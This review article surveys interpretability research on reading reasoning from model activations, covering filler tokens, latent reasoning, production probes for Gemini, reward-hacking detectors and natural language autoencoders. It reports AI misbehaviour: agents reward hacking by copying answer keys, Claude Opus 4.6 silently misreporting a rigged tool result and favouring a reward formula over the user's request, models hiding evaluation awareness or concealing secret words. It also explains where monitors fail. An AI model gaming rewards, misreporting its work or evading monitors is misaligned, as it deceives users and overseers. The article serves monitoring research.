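Replacing the activation just before a word unsurprisingly changes the word. The final answer's stability is more interesting, since it suggests that the model can name a different candidate without changing its eventual choice. But Han and colleagues ran this experiment after seeing the first one fail, and hadn't specified how large an effect on the answer would count as important. The model also still had access to the puzzle and all its earlier reasoning, so it may have recovered from the change rather than been unaffected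 by it.

### Which early signals survive the objection

The imminent-word explanation casts the most doubt on the results in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), because the study relies mainly on the logit lens, a readout of likely next words. It compared the logit lens signal for the correct answer with whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two agreed at only 61.9% of steps, averaged across nine models and seven benchmarks.

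Li and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to models that have already committed to an answer and keep writing. But once a model has written its answer, the next word is usually something else, so the logit lens may stop showing the answer, which would create the opposite kind of disagreement. Separately, they found that replacing some of the later text at steps where the signal was stable left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that this text is dispensable.

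Probe results from before any reasoning are much safer, because the next word is not a candidate answer. Cox and colleagues placed their probes at a colon, where the next word begins the reasoning. The same is true of the tool decisions. The serious alternative explanation for these results is that the probe detects a property of the question rather than a choice the model has made. Distinguishing the two requires an intervention limited to the prompt.

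The main finding of Boppana and colleagues also still holds. Forced answering doesn't depend on a probe, and in this kind of task option letters rarely appear in the text before the conclusion. Han and colleagues say that their work changes what can be inferred from such results, not the measurements themselves. On easy questions, a reasoning model can often give its final answer before it has written any reasoning, and a suitable probe can read that answer. In the replacement experiments, other models often followed a bad argument to a different answer, which suggests that the early answer is a revisable guess. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the Python question shows that at least one confident answer could be revised, but a single case can't show how many of the others could be.

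## Information at token positions that carry no words

A probe that reads a number from a written chain of thought may be detecting the word at the probed position or the word the model will write next. Filler tokens largely remove both possibilities, because a row of dots is the same for every question and the token after a dot is almost always another dot. If the activations at the dots differ between a question about tungsten and one about iron, attention must have carried that difference from the question.

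The dots could still hold only a copy of the question. A trained probe could find 74 at a dot where the model had copied only the name "tungsten", because the probe itself could have learned tungsten's atomic number. The logit lens is less open to this objection because it is not trained and so cannot learn atomic numbers.

### Early models and filler

The first results were negative. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest reasoning sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks and fell slightly on some.

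Filler tokens may not help with such tasks. Extra positions let a model do more computation in parallel, but each filler token passes through the same number of layers as any other token, so the computation gets no deeper. Written reasoning avoids this limit because each token the model chooses becomes input to the first layer.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, therefore built a task that suits parallel work. The input is a list of vectors of digits, and the model has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens:

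$$\exists\, i<j<k:\quad x_i + x_j + x_k \equiv 0 \pmod{10}.$$

Attention compares positions in pairs, so triples are hard to check in one pass. With filler dots, each dot can add up one pair of inputs in one layer, then look in the next layer for a third input that completes the triple. The model can then check at the answer position whether any dot found a match. A list of 12 vectors has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so using one dot per pair takes fewer dots than using one per triple.

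A transformer with 34 million parameters solved this task perfectly with dots, but without them it failed on longer lists, even after five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions that went through the pairs in parallel. It did not learn to use them when later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, as in ordinary reasoning.

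In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt found that newer commercial models benefit from filler without special training. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition maths rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt counted to 300 before the answer. The gain was the same when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", so it didn't come just from a hint that the model had extra time to think. In a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 34% of questions that chain three facts together with filler. Brauer and colleagues report that it answered 18% without filler.

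### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues examined the internal workings of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They first confirmed that filler helps both models answer without written reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54%, 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
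| Give one letter of a recalled name | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on slightly easier equations. Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model has to use information from the question at the filler positions.

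In DeepSeek V3 without filler tokens, the answer position directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question, with the peak at layer 40 of 61. With 100 dots as filler, it directed 3–4% to the question and 18% to the dots, which in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots. Information seems to pass from the question through the dots to the answer, although attention weights show only which positions the model reads from, not what information it takes from them.

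To find out what the dots contain, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and dot, and counted how often the top-ranked number was the one they were looking for. For questions like the tungsten one, the first atomic number appeared most strongly at the first few dots and the second at later dots. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer.

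When the model answered wrongly, the two atomic numbers were still present but the correct sum was almost absent. The correct sum was among the five top-ranked numbers, pooled over the dots, in 44% of correct cases and 7% of incorrect ones. The paper concludes that the model retrieved the facts but failed to add them. But the search covered only the correct sum, so a model that had computed 81 instead of 80 would look the same as one that had computed no sum.

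The system of equations provides better evidence of computation because it involves no recall. A prompt might set $x = 50$ and $y = 2x - 21$, then ask for $2y - 29$. Solving this step by step gives 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, and only 50 is in the prompt. In DeepSeek V3, the value of $y$ was among the five top-ranked numbers at the dots in 95% of correctly answered cases, the final answer in 65%, and $x$ in 22%. If the model had merely copied the prompt to the dots, $x$ should have been the easiest number to find. When the researchers scored each case against the numbers from another case, all these rates fell below 2%.

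In a written solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. At the dots, the values instead appeared in the same order of depth as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. This fits the view that filler adds width but not depth, though Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as visual and limited to one task.

### Reading the dots without knowing the answer

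Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that, unlike those maps, doesn't require knowing in advance which number to look for. At each dot and each layer in the upper half of the model, it takes the logit-lens probabilities and subtracts their average over all questions, which removes tokens that always appear. It then adds up the differences for each token and gives the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model, which guesses what the first model was working on.

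Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the judge, had the correct intermediate values among its top two guesses in 82–94% of correctly answered cases, depending on the task and model. The judge raised some of these figures considerably. For two-fact questions in DeepSeek V3, both numbers were the top two numbers on the list in only 35% of cases, but the judge named both in 82%.

Two controls help explain the difference. Removing every non-numeric token lowered the judge's success to 36%, and replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered it to 39%. Brauer and colleagues infer that the judge selects its answers from the list rather than making them up. That seems broadly right, but the 39% suggests that the judge's knowledge of chemistry also contributes. The lists contain names of elements, which the judge can turn into numbers even when the numbers are missing. On the equations, where there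 are no such names, the judge did not improve on the 82% that the top two numbers already achieved.

### Transplanting the dots

To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues used activation patching on the key-value cache. They took pairs of questions with the same given number but different facts, such as "silicon plus 62" (76) and "tungsten plus 62" (136). They ran DeepSeek V3 on both questions, then replaced the cached entries for the dots in the silicon run (the target) with those from the tungsten run (the donor). If the answer depends on the dots, the answer in the target run should move from 76 towards 136.

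Over 500 pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens, but the model gave that answer in only 13% of cases. The figure was 22% when the model had originally answered the donor question correctly and the target question incorrectly.

A rank of 11 means that ten other tokens still score higher, so the token's probability is at most 1/11 and probably much lower. A token can therefore rise many ranks without changing the output. The rise in rank shows that the dots influence the answer, and the swap rate measures how often replacing them is enough to determine it.

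The transplant usually isn't enough, perhaps because it leaves the original question in place, where the answer position can still attend to it directly. DeepSeek V3 answers 54% of these questions correctly with no filler at all, so it can often reach 76 without the dots. Blocking attention from the answer to the question during the transplant would show how much this direct route matters.

For the equations, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but the model gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%. Most changes therefore produced a third number, which is closer to damage than to causal use in the strict sense, but damage alone would not explain why the donor's answer rose so far in rank.

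### Moving one fact at a time

Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the positions on their logit-lens maps matter. They used two-fact questions with 50 dots, which together with the surrounding tokens gave 53 filler positions. They marked a position as holding a fact if that fact was the top-ranked number there at one or more layers in over 15% of cases. To move only the first fact, they paired questions that differed only in that fact, such as "tungsten plus carbon" and "iron plus carbon". They paired questions in the same way to move only the second.

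| Fact that differs | Positions replaced | Rise in rank of donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it was decoded | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it was decoded | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Twelve positions produced 93% of the full rise in rank for the first fact, and 16 produced 85% for the second. Decodability was a good guide to location here, unlike in the vision transformer that counts objects. The result looks weaker when measured by complete swaps. The 12 positions produced only 59% as many as the whole filler, and the 16 produced 39%, although there were few swaps. Stricter thresholds for marking a position also weakened the result, so each fact seems to be spread over several positions.

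The transplant replaced the cached entries at every layer, so it supports the left-to-right part of the map but gives no evidence about the layers. It also moved everything the dots contained about the donor question, so the answer position might be reading the number 74, the name "tungsten" or both. A method such as distributed alignment search, which swaps only part of an activation, could help distinguish these possibilities.

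### Changing the filler instead of the question

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on arithmetic and multiplication with counting as filler, and found that the gains varied by model. Claude Opus 4.5 gained about ten percentage points on each task, while several models gained nothing on one task or both.

The choice of filler could greatly affect accuracy. Using lists of animals as filler cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from 90.6% to zero because the model stopped giving short answers. Filler can therefore change how a model responds as well as what it computes, and a change in accuracy alone doesn't show which has happened.

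For their internal analysis, they used Qwen3-235B and asked it how many distinct variables a piece of code assigns. A hundred tokens of animal names helped a lot with this task, and a hundred tokens of Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. They copied the activations of the animal filler into a run with Fibonacci filler, one layer at a time, and calculated

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{Fibonacci}}{\text{animals} - \text{Fibonacci}},$$

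where each term is an accuracy.

| Layer patched (of 94) | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Patching a single position had no meaningful effect, but patching the whole filler at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered over 90% of the difference. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers.

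At layer 0, the activations contain little besides the filler words, so replacing all of them is almost the same as typing animal names in the first place, and the model then processes them as it would animal names. High recovery there does not show that early layers compute anything useful, and Baherwani and colleagues note that early activations may only steer what happens later. The decline in recovery between layers 30 and 70 is more informative because it suggests that later positions take in information from the filler at those depths, after which patching the filler is too late to have much effect.

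They also trained linear probes to predict the correct count from the average activation over the filler. At layer 75, accuracy was 70.0% with animals, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler, compared with 20% for guessing. They found nothing with probes on a single position. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/150, which suggests a test set of 150 problems and a standard error of about four points. The advantage for animals is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

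At layer 0, the probe performed at chance even with animals, but patching that layer recovered 95% of the difference. An activation can evidently affect the answer without containing any information about it, by setting up better conditions for later layers.

### A gain without access to the question

Another experiment blocked attention from the filler to everything before it, so the filler could not contain anything about the question. On four-digit multiplication with no worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with counting as filler, and 60.7% with counting when attention was blocked. The average log-probability gain was also nearly the same in the two counting conditions, at 0.63 and 0.64.

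The model did not produce this gain by working on the particular multiplication at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may redistribute attention or shift the positions of later tokens. The gain is small, but it recurred in a second set of runs, where accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with the block in place.

This is compatible with the results for DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, because the two studies changed different things. The transplants by Brauer and colleagues kept the filler fixed and exchanged questions, so they isolate what the filler contains about a question. Baherwani and colleagues patched between kinds of filler, which isolates why animals work better as filler than Fibonacci numbers. A model could store facts about the question at the dots and also benefit from filler for unrelated reasons.

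The tasks also differ, in that an atomic number has a name that the logit lens can find at a single dot, while counting variables has no such obvious intermediate value. A model might build up the count from small contributions at many positions, which a probe would detect only after averaging. The failure to recover anything from one position is also consistent with the transplant results, since the transplants moved at least 12 positions. Results also vary between models. Brauer and colleagues found that filler helped another Qwen model slightly with letters but not with addition.

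The masking result exposes a gap in the evidence for DeepSeek V3. The transplants show that its answers depend partly on what the dots contain, but not that this dependence accounts for the rise from 31% to 61% on the equations. Repeating the equation test with the dots blocked from attending to the question would show how much of the rise depends on their access to it.

### Latent reasoning steps

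Some experimental models reason without tokens. In COCONUT, the model's final activation becomes the next input without first being converted to a word. CODI also reasons in activations, and its training makes them resemble those of a model that writes out its reasoning. Unlike filler dots, these latent steps make the computation deeper, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

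Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, studied both methods in models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six latent steps. They first stopped the model after each step and made it answer. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the models needed only a few steps to solve most of the problems they could solve at all. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, the number solved often kept growing up to the sixth step.

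Under this measure, a problem counts as solved from the first step at which the answer is right, even if the model later changes its answer. CommonsenseQA has five options, so six independent random guesses would include the right one 74% of the time. An early correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has settled on it.

Li and colleagues also set one step at a time to zero and let the model continue. This changed about 10–20% of answers or more in several GSM8K tests, but mostly under 10% on CommonsenseQA. The most sensitive step was often in the middle. They distinguish the "availability" of an answer from its "stability", since the right answer may be readable at one step while later steps still affect whether the model keeps it. The same distinction applies to early answers in written reasoning. Zeroing a step is a drastic change, but replacing it with an average or adding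 noise gave similar patterns across the steps.

To look for competing answers, they ran the models several times on yes-or-no questions and kept those that sometimes ended in "yes" and sometimes in "no". At each step $t$ they calculated

$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big),$$

which is 0.5 when both answers are equally likely and near zero when one dominates. According to the model's own output probabilities, one answer dominated from the first steps. According to a probe on the latent activations, both remained likely until the score dropped at the last step.

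Li and colleagues take this to mean that the output favours one answer while the activations still keep the other available. But the probe could also score high because it finds no usable information about the answer. It would then give both options a probability near one half, just as it would if the activations kept both available. Checking how accurately the probe predicts each run's final answer at each step would help to distinguish these explanations.

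## Monitors and written descriptions of activations in use

A monitor on a deployed model can work on correlation alone, because its operators only need alarms in most dangerous cases and few harmless ones. But the correlation has to hold in deployment, so the alarm rates in dangerous and harmless cases must both stay close to those the developers measured. An explanation of the correlation mainly helps people predict when these rates will change. For example, someone who knows that an evaluation-awareness probe responds to layout can expect false alarms on real requests laid out like exam questions.

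### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose a probe detects 99% of dangerous cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one case in 10,000 is dangerous, a million cases include 100 dangerous ones, and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$P(D \mid A) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098,$$

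or about 1%. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, 99% of the same probe's alarms would be right. The AUC gives no warning of the difference, because it doesn't depend on how common the danger is.

For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. A test with a few thousand harmless cases is too small to measure such a rate. Checking each alarm with a second detector is often more practical. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its errors independently, it would keep 98 of the 99 true alarms and only about 100 of the false ones. Real errors are rarely independent, however. For example, a harmless question about computer viruses may well set off both detectors.

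### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind faced these trade-offs when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the work, which informed the probes the company deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe adds very little to the cost of running it, whereas having an equally capable model read every conversation could double that cost.

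When setting the alarm thresholds, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless questions about security, which closely resemble attacks. All the test sets differed in some way from the data they used for training and for setting thresholds.

The difference that mattered most was length. The probes trained on short prompts, but the ordinary long prompts in the tests averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its score over all tokens gives a 90-token request in such a prompt one ten-thousandth of the weight. Taking the highest score of any token has the opposite problem, since every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average:

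$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is a learned attention weight.

| Classifier | Ordinary short requests flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
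| Attention-pooled probe, highest token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Other probes found the information in the same layer, so the activations contained it despite the linear probe's 99% miss rate. An attention-pooled probe trained directly on long prompts missed 1.3% of the long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much.

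Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as the selected probe by reading the text. The signs of an attack are in the prompt, so the probe's advantage here is that it costs less, not that it has access to hidden information. If attacks were as rare as one in 10,000 short requests, the rates in the table imply that about 1.3% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a two-stage system, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and passes the remaining requests to a language model. Passing on about 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers found the best operating point on the test data. They caution that none of this significantly reduces the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

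### Detecting reward hacking

Agents based on language models sometimes earn a high score through a shortcut their developers didn't intend, such as copying an answer key. This is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for detecting it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Goodfire first measured reward hacking in three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks, and found it in 50–96% of runs. Its examples include copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, neither of which has to involve cheating. It then took a difference of means over simple synthetic code examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. It reports that probes for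 this signal detect cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes generalise well beyond their training data.

Here, by contrast, hacking is so common that a monitor that flagged every run would be right 50–96% of the time. The share of correct alarms on such benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the share that would be correct where hacking is rare. The false-alarm rate on honest runs is a better guide.

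The title also makes a claim about what the model knows, but the detection result requires only a direction that is more active during hacking. To show that a model knows it is cheating, researchers would have to show at least that it applies the concept of cheating to its own action and that doing so affects what it does next.

Goodfire supports its interpretation with the internet texts that activate the direction most strongly. One is about manufacturers who build computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another is about a neural network that hid information in an image. These texts suggest that the direction isn't just an artifact of the synthetic code. However, both describe cheating by someone else, and a model might represent "cheating" the same way whenever it reads about a hack, whoever is responsible.

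Running the model over another model's transcripts would help test for this, and ablating the direction during a task would show whether the direction influences the hacking. The answer could affect the remedy, though not the accuracy of the alarms. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that misunderstood the task, but they would do little for one that recognises a forbidden shortcut and takes it anyway.

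### Training a model to describe activations

A researcher uses a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Other methods have a language model describe an activation in words. In Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, a researcher copies an activation into a run on a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are models trained to answer questions about activations. Training them requires examples with known answers.

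Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method, developed at Anthropic, works like a sparse autoencoder with a written description in place of the list of features:

1. The researchers record an activation $h$, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up the target model, and scale it to length one.
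2. A copy of the target model, the **verbalizer**, receives a prompt that asks for a description. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second copy, the **reconstructor**, contains only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, without seeing $h$ or the original text, and produces an estimate $\hat h$.
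4. Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to a smaller error more likely.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The Claude versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. The unexplained 20 to 40% of the variance could still include something important.

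Untrained copies of the model produced nonsense in the verbalizer's role, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a passage and focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The descriptions read like reports of thoughts partly because the summaries did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement for general readers, presents the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, but the training objective can't guarantee that it does.

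That objective does not require the two copies to use words in their normal sense, so they might have developed a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether descriptions mention information that the activations should contain, in five settings where they knew the right answer. Scores generally rose during training, though sometimes only a little. For instance, the verbalizer for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on a classification task. As they point out, a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five, so the tests can compare verbalizers but can't show that a verbalizer finds anything a reader would miss.

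### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method to investigate odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the language of the answer appeared in the descriptions well before the model began writing in it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared. In the Russian case, mentions of Russian began before the word "vodka" in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

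This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This finding is good support for the description, because the description had led to a specific prediction about something outside the model.

In another case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on its own answer. To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which use gradients to estimate how SAE features affect an answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the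 final answer more strongly than the tool's result did.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

A third kind of check used steering. When the prompt contained a reward formula that favoured even numbers, Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference:

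$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}}}{\lVert \hat h_{\text{edited}} - \hat h_{\text{original}} \rVert}.$$

Odd answers became more common than with a random direction. However, the setting was fragile, and the behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The result is also weaker evidence for the description than it may appear, because the reconstructor can turn any pair of texts into a direction. It would support the verbalizer specifically only if editing the verbalizer's description worked better than making the same edit to an invented one.

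The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They generated descriptions for 50 random tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced such a suspicion. For comparison, they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

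Checking 50 descriptions per transcript makes false alarms more likely, since an error rate of 0.1% per description would flag about 5% of transcripts. With 50 transcripts for comparison, the true flag rate in ordinary coding sessions could also be as high as 14%, so flag rates just above 5% in evaluations are weak evidence. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce the flags, but it also changed the format. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness increased the flags, but a verbalizer could detect the added direction whether or not the model's assessment of its situation had changed.

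### Where the words come from

A verbalizer has a language model's general knowledge, so it may state something it inferred rather than something the activation contains. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in two earlier methods, Patchscopes and a fine-tuned verbalizer called LIT. The test questions covered facts such as the currency of a country named in a prompt.

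| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Same model, given the text and no activations | 64% | 68% |

The last row shows that these questions can be answered without the activations, so a good score on them is no evidence that a verbalizer reveals how the target model works. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the prompt from the activations, and answering from the rebuilt prompt worked about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. When they gave the verbalizer facts that the target model lacked, the verbalizer often answered from its own knowledge. This is the same problem as with an overly flexible probe, which can learn the task itself.

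Training on reconstruction does not solve this problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. If the verbalizer and reconstructor both associate the name of one Korean king with the whole Joseon dynasty, the name helps rebuild activations from any text about the dynasty, including texts that never mention him. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore separates the quality of the reconstruction from whether each claim is true of the activation.

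Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many invented details of this kind, including that king. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were more reliable about the theme of a text than about names or quotations. The invented details were usually related to the text, and deleting related ones harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones. This fits the argument that a false statement can be useful for identification. Deleting true claims did the most harm on average, but the pattern was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

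The developers accept that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation encodes, but they argue that it has less opportunity to do so than a model questioned afterwards, because it receives one activation instead of the whole text. They also give more weight to unprompted statements, since a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer. They look for themes that recur over several tokens and use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They found that recurring claims are more often true, but they could check this only for claims about the text. The pattern may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with.

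Another experiment comes closer to such a check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in a system for scoring its responses. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a fictitious Oxford study. The agent could discover that the model knew of the flaws when given written descriptions of its activations, even without access to any training data, but SAE features didn't help it do so.

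But the verbalizer was itself a copy of the altered model, so it had also learned about the study. Its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge rather than on the activations. This matters for the claim that the descriptions show what the model was representing at a given moment, but hardly for an audit, because either way the agent learns what the model was taught. Running the same verbalizer on activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help to distinguish the two sources.

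In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduced this ambiguity by studying models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model, and descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of the models. The word probably came from the activations, because a verbalizer built for the original model contains no information about the secret word.

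### Later tests and improvements

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language, using either the passage itself or descriptions of four to eight activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question.

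This is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found for the earlier methods, and it suggests that the descriptions contain information that the model picks up but does not report when asked. However, the verbalizer had extra training that the text-only model lacked, which may have made it better at inferring this information. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the text did contain clues that a stronger model could use.

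All the scores rose during the first 100 training steps, but from step 100 to step 500 the descriptions became less informative about historical period and about the methods Qwen used to solve maths problems. Reconstruction kept improving, so it can't be used to measure how useful the descriptions are. In a separate experiment, Bazzani and Mossing substantially improved accuracy by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during a final 50 steps. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

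In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training signal instead. Their method models the whole range of activations compatible with a description. Across three families of open models, it was as useful as the original method and limited the growth of invented claims during training. In the Claude models, by contrast, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat.

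Descriptions have been less helpful for explaining why a model behaves as it does. *Would this change your answer?* examined whether activation tools help predict how editing a prompt will change a model's behaviour.

None of the three tools tested in a 2026 paper, including natural language autoencoders, improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour. But they explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where editing the prompt changed the behaviour, so the reader still had to infer causes from correlations.

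### Descriptions as monitors

Generating these descriptions takes a lot of computation, which limits how widely they can be used. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text. This worked well for signs that Qwen was making up a result, which persisted throughout the invented passage. It worked badly for secret words, which were most visible at the start of a response and faded as the average covered more tokens.

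Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explained that the company's interpretability team had moved from trying to understand neural networks completely to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought, which leaves less for a text monitor to read.

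Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

A monitor that is too unreliable to use alone can still be worth adding to others. If text monitors miss 10 of 100 dangerous cases and an activation monitor catches half of those 10, only 5 get through. The benefit depends on the two kinds of monitor missing different cases, which is most plausible when the model leaves the relevant reasoning out of its text.
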